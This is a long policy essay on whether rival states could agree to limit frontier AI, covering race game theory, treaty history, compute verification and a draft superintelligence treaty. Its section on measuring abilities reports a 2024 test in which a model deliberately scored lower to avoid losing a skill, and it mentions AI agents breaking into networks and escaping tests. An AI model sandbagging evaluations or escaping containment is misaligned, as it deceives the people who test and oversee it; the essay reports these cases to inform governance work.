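In Ireland, a citizens' assembly led to a binding decision. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposal, and voters approved the change in a referendum in May 2018. A government could put the main terms of an AI treaty through the same steps before ratifying it. This would take a year or more, and it would work only in countries that hold free votes.

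## Why rival states hesitate to bind themselves

A government can believe that an AI treaty would leave every country better off and still refuse to join. If it complied while its main rival cheated, it could end up worse off than if neither had signed. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when this fear should stop an agreement.

### A race between two states

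In an illustrative game with invented numbers, two states each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race or both hold back, they stay equal and get 5 each. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, which leaves both states with −20 instead. If neither races, there is no such risk.

Suppose a state racing alone creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If its rival holds back, racing gives it a 90 percent chance of a payoff of 10 and a 10 percent chance of −20, for an expected payoff of 7 (9 − 2). Holding back too would give it 5, so racing is better.

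If the rival races, a state that holds back wins nothing and still faces the 10 percent risk, so it can expect −2. If it joins the race, the risk rises, say to 15 percent. It then has an 85 percent chance of 5, worth 4.25, and a 15 percent chance of −20, worth −3, for a total of 1.25, so racing is better again. Both states therefore race and get 1.25, although both could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise even if it were certain the other would keep it.

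If AI is more dangerous, a state's best choice depends on what its rival does. Suppose the risk is 20 percent with one racer and 25 percent with two. If the rival holds back, racing gives 8 − 4 = 4, which is less than the 5 from holding back too. If the rival races, holding back gives −4, which is worse than the 3.75 − 5 = −1.25 from racing too.

| The rival | Hold back (10% risk) | Race (10% risk) | Hold back (20% risk) | Race (20% risk) |
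|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Races | −2 | 1.25 | −4 | −1.25 |

At the higher risk, each state does best by copying the other, so its choice depends on r, the probability it assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 5r − 4(1 − r), or 9r − 4. Racing is worth 4r − 1.25(1 − r), or 5.25r − 1.25. The two are equal when 3.75r = 2.75, so r is about 0.73. A state that is 60 percent sure its rival will hold back should race, and one that is 80 percent sure should hold back, although both fear the same catastrophe.

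### What each side has to believe

Agreement therefore depends on how dangerous each state thinks racing is and on what it expects the other to do, and one unworried state is enough to prevent it. Suppose Beijing puts the risk from a lone racer at 20 percent and Washington at 5 percent. Washington expects a payoff of 8.5 from racing alone, so it races. If Beijing knows this, its best response is to race too, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint.

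American officials have expressed doubts on both points. When a reporter asked President Trump about the risk of human extinction from AI, he said he had no concerns about it and worried instead about failing to "win A.I.", according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Big Problem With Slowing Down AI*. His adviser David Sacks said of China, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as quoted in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Reliable inspections could address Sacks's objection, but they would not change Trump's position, because a president who sees almost no danger would want to race even if he knew that China was holding back. Before agreeing to limits, he would need evidence that American AI could seriously harm the United States.

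Chinese leaders talk more about danger, but not always about dangers that both countries share. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI a threat to China's political security, according to Exame's *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026). That gives Beijing a reason to control chatbots at home, but little reason to slow its most advanced laboratories. China's foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's September call for pacing as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

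These statements are imperfect evidence of what either government believes. A leader may hide alarm so that a rival offers to slow down first, or exaggerate the danger to persuade the rival to slow down. Accepting a limit that required sacrifice would be better evidence, but neither government has done so.

### Formal work on AI races

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same two situations in a more general model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In their model, two countries each develop it at a normal pace or accelerate at the expense of safety. The country that gets there first receives A, the other receives B, and accelerating costs both of them c in expected harm. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance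 x of coming first, where x is below one half. They face a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival stays cautious. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.3, accelerating raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 2. If c is above 2, neither country wants to abandon mutual caution, but each must still expect the other to stay cautious.

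Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. A country that cheats then risks a permanent race, which can deter it if caution benefits it more than racing in the meantime. This threat weakens as AGI gets closer because the punishment would last for less time, so on this reasoning an agreement becomes harder to keep when it is most needed.

The level of risk that justifies restraint depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. In the illustrative game, a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, and racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 17 percent. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a similar game in which mutual restraint has a value of zero. There, a 10 percent risk is enough to make a pause stable if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent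 risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. These ratios will seem modest to someone who expects human extinction, but not to an official who imagines a severe cyberattack.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also consider a gap in ability between the states. They find the temptation to race strongest when the two are nearly level. When one is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it. The illustrative game shows why a weaker state might refuse a freeze. If mutual restraint locked in 7 for the United States and 3 for China, China would do better by racing alone, which would give it 4 even at a 20 percent risk.

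Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, which would make a pause more plausible. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the Bletchley summit, but Trump revoked the order, and later summits produced few firm obligations. One of the seven authors is Anthony Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

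Tan (2025) is far bleaker, arguing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, even the risk of an enormous shared catastrophe does not deter anyone. The catastrophe would hit the state that waits as hard as the state that races. Suppose the risk is 25 percent whether one state races or two, and the catastrophe is a loss of 20. Against a racer, holding back is then worth −5 and racing −1.25, a difference of 3.75. With a loss of 200, the values would be −50 and −46.25, and the difference would still be 3.75.

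The result depends on the assumption that one state's restraint does not reduce the risk. If restraint cut the risk from 25 to 20 percent, and a catastrophe were valued at −200, holding back against a racing rival would be worth −40, better than the −46.25 from racing too. A second racer probably does add danger, because it gives the first less time to test its models and creates another place where control can fail.

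Other work is just as divided. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single round between the United States and China and finds that each would sabotage the other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The models show which assumption produces which conclusion, but they cannot measure how large the danger is.

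### Companies, voters and other states

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their countries' AI development, but in the United States, private companies race one another as well as China. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, staff and investors, so companies can be caught in the same trap as states, as The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* points out. A government can free its companies from that trap by imposing one rule on all of them, but nobody has similar authority over the United States and China.

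Domestic politics also gives leaders interests that differ from their country's. A president may be blamed for slower growth before the next election, while a successor gets the credit for avoiding a disaster. But voters can also push for slower AI development. The Brussels Times reported that local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 American data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If Chinese officials expect American voters to slow AI anyway, they have less reason to offer anything in return for a treaty.

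The more rivals a state has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will hold back. Suppose a state has three rivals, each 90 percent likely to hold back, and they decide independently. The chance that all three do so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent. If one defector can spoil the agreement, this chance is just short of the 73.3 percent needed in the illustrative game. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore be a better start than one that depends on every country with a large data centre, though it would have to expand if others caught up.

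### Treaties take years

Even governments that wanted to agree might be too slow. The table measures time from the first prominent proposal, although the starting dates are debatable.

| Treaty | First prominent proposal | Entry into force | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | India, April 1954 | October 1963 | 9½ years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11½ years |
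| Biological Weapons Convention | Britain, August 1968 | March 1975 | 6½ years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Finland, Norway and Sweden, April 1983 | January 1989 | Almost 6 years |
| Landmine ban | Campaigners, October 1992 | March 1999 | 6½ years |

These agreements succeeded, but the comprehensive test ban is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. The institution that Finland, Norway and their partners proposed in September would start work in spring 2033 if it took as long as the Biological Weapons Convention.

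AI moves much faster. ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. At that rate, an ability that only the best American models have now will reach Chinese models by next summer. This could happen about ten times in the period the ozone protocol took. AI agents broke into Hugging Face less than three years after the Bletchley Declaration. A treaty that named specific models or abilities could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

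Some agreements have been reached quickly, however. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and finished the partial test ban ten days later. Their governments signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. The three governments had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both superpowers. The negotiators also left out underground tests, the part of a ban that would have required inspectors. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere with its own instruments, and both could keep developing weapons through underground tests.

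Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, nine months after formal talks on it began, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. A 1985 framework convention had already settled the general purpose, and scientists had reported the ozone hole that same year. Few companies made the harmful chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, had come to accept limits. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, and restrictions on trade with non-members gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join.

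Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers and a recent shock. But ozone-depleting chemicals had potential substitutes, whereas no company offers a safer product that would give a state the same military and economic advantages as frontier AI. Governments could follow the example of the 1963 partial nuclear test ban and leave out whatever they cannot yet check. That would be quick, but it might not slow the race, since the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the ban than before it.

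### Conditional and step-by-step commitments

A state can reduce the danger of being left behind by making its promise depend on its rival's conduct. On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within weeks. A conditional promise does not guarantee that the other side will keep its part. An earlier informal pause, which began in 1958, ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. But if a rival resumes, a conditional promise lets a government do the same without breaking its word.

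A treaty can be written to take effect only after certain states ratify it. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications by states that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could wait until both the United States and China had ratified it. Neither country would have to restrain itself before the other, but either could block the treaty by not ratifying it.

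*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines a framework convention on AI to which states would add detailed protocols later. This approach worked quickly for the ozone layer but slowly for the climate. Governments adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emission targets entered into force only in 2005, without the United States. A framework convention therefore does not by itself create the political will to adopt protocols.

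A protocol can also keep up with technology if states review its limits regularly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several proposed treaties with thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under one of them, members would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Annual reviews would be slow for AI, but much faster than negotiating and ratifying a new treaty for each change.

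Small steps also reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If every payoff in the game were a tenth as large, a state would still need to be 73 percent sure of its rival. But a mistake would do it only a tenth as much harm, and each kept promise could raise its confidence before the next, larger one. Critics reply that there is no time for this. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, advises against starting with measures that only keep open the option of a later shutdown, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". If that is right, a slow series of successful small steps could still end in catastrophe. But a full shutdown also needs the consent of governments that have so far refused much weaker measures.

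The terms of an agreement can also make cheating less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests choosing the type of agreement that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. If a lone winner in the illustrative game had to give 2 of its 10 points to the state left behind, the confidence needed for restraint at the higher risk would fall from 73 to about 31 percent. But the winner might be powerful enough to keep everything, so states would have to share some of the benefits, such as access to models, before the race was decided.

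*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal. A credible penalty can make restraint the better choice. If it reduced a lone racer's prize from 10 to 7, racing at the 10 percent risk would give 4.3 instead of 7, less than the 5 from restraint. China would also have to believe that the threat would end once it complied. Otherwise it would have a strong reason to race towards independence from American technology.

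The United States might be able to take a first step alone. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gain much of their speed by following American ones, for example by training on the outputs of American models, and that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies delayed releases by six months, their rivals would have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. This weakens the claim that any American caution gives China the lead. But delaying releases for longer testing would not stop companies from building more capable models internally.

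### Safety work that rivals could share

Some cooperation does not require either side to slow down. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety even if it does not trust China or share frontier models with it. For example, if a Chinese company properly isolates its test environments, its AI agents are less likely to break into an American hospital's computer systems.

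There is a nuclear precedent for sharing safety measures with a rival. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described American measures against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. Measures such as locks on Soviet warheads made Americans safer without making the warheads more powerful.

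Rival states have to choose carefully which AI safety work to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests of a model's ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can expose sensitive information. Research on making models follow instructions is also awkward to share, because a more obedient model is usually a better product and a more useful military tool. Methods for isolating test computers, common formats for incident reports and research on verifying agreements help a competitor less. Even in these areas, if an AI agent escapes, engineers should fix the weakness that let it out before describing it to a rival.

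The Indian Express considers crisis communication the most feasible area for agreement, followed by common evaluation methods. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares such measures with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and their 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. The hotline and the agreement did not limit either side's arsenal, but American leaders used the hotline to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973.

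Shared safety work could make racing more attractive. Suppose better containment reduced the risk in the illustrative game from 20 to 10 percent with one racer, and from 25 to 15 percent with two. Two racing states would each get 1.25 instead of −1.25. But a state racing against a restrained rival would get 7 instead of 4, so mutual restraint would no longer be stable. Since the United States and China are already racing, a safer race would be an improvement for both. It would leave them worse off only if they would otherwise have been close to an agreement to hold back.

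## Whether compliance could be checked and enforced

Before governments can check an agreement on frontier AI, they have to decide what inspectors will examine. Inspectors can count chips and data centres. A training run, the process that produces a new model, uses electricity and leaves computer records. A finished model is a file that has to be tested to find out what it can do. Incident reports are hard to check because an inspector has to notice what is missing. If a company does not report that its AI agent broke into someone else's network, the victim can reveal it, but outsiders may never hear of an accident that stays inside the laboratory.

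Inspectors have to confirm both that a country uses its declared AI computing as it claims and that it has no large amount of undeclared computing, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The second check is needed because a country could pass every inspection at its declared sites and still train a forbidden model at a secret one.

### How many chips a training run needs

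Developers measure training compute in arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier AI covers models that took more than 10²⁶ of them to train, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic useful rate is 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds for the job, or almost 8,000 years. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, so a developer that wants to finish in that time needs

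2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

These chips would cost about $1 billion at the 2025 price given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They would draw about 32 megawatts of power, based on figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site of that size is hard to hide because it needs large cooling equipment that shows up on satellite images. Cheating would be slightly easier for a developer willing to wait a year, who could manage with about 8,000 chips.

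### How the number shrinks

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, it will be 27 times as efficient after three years, and a model of the same ability will need about 1,200 chips. Those chips would cost under $40 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford.

The figure of three comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain had risen to about fourfold a year.

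| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 5,400 |
| 3 times | 1,200 |
| 4 times | 500 |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 220 |

Later work suggests that a small secret project might gain less than this. Hans Gundlach and colleagues concluded in 2025 that much of the past improvement appears only in large training runs, and that small models have progressed far more slowly. But progress can jump. Ho's group credited a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold saving. AI systems that speed up research could also make the past rate a poor guide.

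The newest and most capable models still take enormous data centres, so governments could check compliance with a limit on the largest training runs for years to come. Keeping a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands is much harder, because reaching a fixed level of ability takes fewer and fewer chips, and more people can afford them each year.

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, estimate that outsiders can find most sites with as few as 10,000 chips as powerful as the H100 if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one open analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. In that analysis, a computer program detected every data centre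 above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

Even large sites might go undetected if their operators hid them. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. In principle, that would be enough for 30 simultaneous training runs of the size in the estimate, though many of these chips probably belong to small buyers with nothing to hide.

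*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growing computing power affects a pause in AI development. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can reach the level at which development stopped, and the less time its rival has to respond. In this model, cooperation lasts only while the necessary monitoring costs neither country more than it gains. Gan finds that this condition holds for about 25 months if both countries verifiably do matching safety research, and for about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but governments would have reason to include a date for stricter inspections in any pause agreement.

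### The proposed methods of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which should still work if another fails. Three use technology (security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use) and three use people (whistle-blowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). The table also includes registers and inspections, on which most of the other methods depend. Its readiness estimates draw on Baker and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

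| Method | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Under a year | Tracing millions of chips that companies have already sold |
| Site inspection | Now | Letting foreigners into sensitive buildings |
| Tamper-evident and on-chip hardware | Roughly two to five years | Refitting or replacing chips |
| Monitoring of power and networks | After further research | Equipment in every data centre, and computers that both sides trust |
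| Protected whistle-blowers and interviews | Now | Legal protection, asylum and the risk of leaked secrets |
| National intelligence | Now | More suspicion between the parties |

A chip register records who owns each AI chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that officials enforcing American export controls try out verification methods before any treaty exists. For example, they could measure how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could also report customers who hire thousands of chips, much as banks report suspicious payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out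 that this comparison is imperfect because an organisation with its own chips does not need a cloud company.

Inspectors can visit declared sites, compare the chips with the register and install cameras. This requires no new technology, but governments and companies would have to admit foreign inspectors to buildings that hold trade secrets and perhaps military work. The US nuclear regulator sets a domestic precedent by keeping two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. However, an inspector looking at 30,000 working chips cannot tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so counting chips is not enough.

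Tamper-evident hardware would help with that. Engineers could put a chip in an enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened it, together with a small secure processor that records or limits what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart thought such a device might take one or two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress on security mechanisms inside the chips themselves and still expected them to take two to five years. The hardest problem is trust, because American and Chinese officials would each worry that a supplier from the other country had left a secret way around the controls.

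Monitors outside the chips could measure power use and record network traffic. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips generally exchange far more data when training a model than when answering questions, so the owners could keep serving customers but would struggle to train a large model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a data centre's traffic as evidence without a processor that both sides trust. The method does not cover computing that a country has not declared.

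Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work to check the results, then add up the hours. Suppose a data centre has 32,000 chips, which provide 280 million chip-hours a year, and its owner can account for 95 percent of those hours. The missing 14 million are too few for the original training run, which takes about 69 million. But if training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model of the same ability would need only 2.6 million hours after three years, and the missing hours would be enough to train five. Inspectors would therefore have to leave fewer hours unexplained each year to give the same assurance.

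Whistle-blowers can reveal a site that no sensor covers, and this is more likely when more people know about it. Suppose 300 people know about a forbidden project, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that all of them stay silent that year is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. With 20 people, it is 82 percent. If a government picks loyal staff and threatens their families, each person's chance of reporting might fall to 0.1 percent, and even a group of 300 would probably stay silent. Offers of asylum could partly offset this, though an engineer in a guarded laboratory may have no safe way to accept one.

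Intelligence agencies already watch foreign data centres without needing the other side's permission. But their evidence is hard to share, because publishing it can expose how they got it. The United States and China would each trust its own agency, while a country such as Kenya would have to take their word for it.

Baker and colleagues warn that checking compliance could also leak sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs the system. They suggest limiting checks to computing on the scale of thousands of chips and requiring several parties to approve any use of a remote off switch.

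### Why abilities are harder to measure than hardware

Governments care more about what a model can do than about how many chips its developer used, so a capability threshold tracks the danger better than a limit on compute. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so by the time a test shows that a model has exceeded the threshold, the model exists and someone could steal it. Inspectors can check a limit on chips or operations before training ends.

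Tests also become less useful as models improve. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, an exam with questions on 57 subjects from law to medicine. The best model at the time, GPT-3, got 44 percent. By the end of 2024 leading models scored around 90 percent, roughly what the researchers had estimated for human experts. When every new model scores near the top, the exam cannot show whether one is much more capable than the others. A treaty that named a particular test would soon need a new one, and governments would have to negotiate each replacement.

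Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, gave an Anthropic model an arithmetic test after letting it read that developers would remove its arithmetic skill if it scored high. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 34 percent. The set-up was artificial and the model is now old, but the result shows that a low score does not prove a lack of ability. A developer who wanted a low score could also train a model to underperform. An evaluator who suspects this can try other prompts or train the model briefly on the task, but such training requires much deeper access than a foreign government is likely to allow.

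Under an international agreement, evaluators would also need proof that the model they tested is the one the company uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a secure part of the chip that executes only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. Even if that worked, they expect many important properties to remain hard to verify because the science of testing is still young.

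Compute is only a proxy for danger, but inspectors can measure it with far less dispute than danger itself. Governments could use a compute threshold to decide which models need tests, then use the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs. A model below the threshold with an unexpectedly dangerous ability would still go untested.

### What would happen to a cheat

A penalty deters cheating if its size, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is greater than the gain from cheating. In the illustrative race with a 10 percent risk, a state gains 2 points by racing while its rival holds back. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 4 points. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 20 points, the loss from the catastrophe itself. Reliable checks also give honest states the confidence they need to hold back. In the riskier version of the game, a state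 has to be 73 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

The threat of losing market access works best against companies. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the European market. The threat is weaker against a secret government laboratory, which has no customers to lose, and against Chinese developers, which have a large market at home.

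Export controls reduce both a country's ability to cheat and its incentive to do so. A country that cannot buy advanced chips, or the Dutch machines that print them, would need years to build its own supply. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. It could instead offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, though China would then have more computing power if the agreement collapsed. Other countries could not easily impose the same penalty on the United States, whose companies design most AI chips. China could restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, as it did during the trade dispute of 2025. It refines most of the world's supply.

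Economic sanctions have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, in the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, counted 34 percent of 204 cases as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had earlier reviewed 40 cases they had counted as successes and accepted only five. Sanctions usually take years to have an effect, while the training run in the estimate takes three months. Sanctions against the United States or China would also cost other countries a great deal.

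Governments can save time by agreeing on penalties beforehand. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions were to return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on states being willing to apply it.

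### A complete draft treaty

Researchers have drafted whole agreements to see how rules, checks and penalties might fit together. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The text by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much more detailed. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

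| Article | Main terms |
|---|---|
| I | States do not develop superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. |
| II | Superintelligence means AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A "covered" cluster has more computing power than 16 H100 chips. |
| III | A council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus and oversees a technical body. |
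| IV | States ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve. |
| V | Within 120 days, states bring all covered clusters into declared and monitored sites. |
| VI | Inspectors track new chips from factory to data centre. States normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. |
| VII | Inspectors monitor how owners use their chips. Owners switch off chips that nobody can check. |
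| VIII | States ban or supervise research that would advance general-purpose AI or make cheating easier. |
| IX | Officials interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. |
| X | States share intelligence, give whistle-blowers asylum and open suspect sites within 24 hours of a council decision. |
| XI | A state under suspicion explains itself within five days. The council can call for sanctions. |
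| XII | As a last resort, states may sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities. |
| XIII | The technical body tests permitted models to see whether the limits need to change. |
| XIV | The council can amend the agreement by consensus. |
| XV | A state can leave with 12 months' notice but must give up its AI clusters and chip-making equipment. |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the amount in the estimate above. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin for better training methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compared it with three other proposals, whose limits were as high as 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The limits differ so much because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

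A low limit is also harder to enforce. A thousand hidden chips could pass 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could find a site of that size. For clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips, the agreement would depend largely on each government searching its own territory honestly while foreign inspectors watched. That might catch a private company, but not a state hiding its own project.

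The council's procedure weakens the inspections further. Every council member must consent to an inspection of a suspect site, so the United States could block one in Texas and China could block one in Xinjiang. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection demanded by one member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence when an inspection is blocked. A refusal would at least alert the other side, but it would not show what was in the building.

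Article XII is the most dangerous part. Scher and colleagues base it on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far this covers an attack that has not yet begun, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but states outside the agreement would not. Scher and colleagues reply that an open threat discourages cheating and that written conditions limit abuse. The threat is believable against a small country, but a mistaken strike between two nuclear powers could start a nuclear war.

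The ban on research is meant to stop developers from needing fewer and fewer chips. If researchers kept improving their methods, the limits on chips would have to fall until inspectors were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues also want to avoid. But research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance frontier AI, both of which would help inspectors. It also predicts that AI will take over much of the research, which would leave inspectors fewer people to interview. In the United States, the ban might also breach the constitutional protection of free speech. The government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

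Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. But they argue that without an agreement, a handful of people at one company might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. This argument will be less persuasive to readers who doubt that superintelligence is near. It also doesn't address the power that the United States and China would have over other countries. The two could amend the agreement for every member, and a state that objected could leave only by giving up most of its AI computing.

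Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the full agreement, so they also outline a gradual route to it. In an early stage, the United States and China would tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of training runs above an agreed size. Each side could already use satellites to check that the other had declared the data centre used for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but it would need inspectors inside to find out what the chips were doing.
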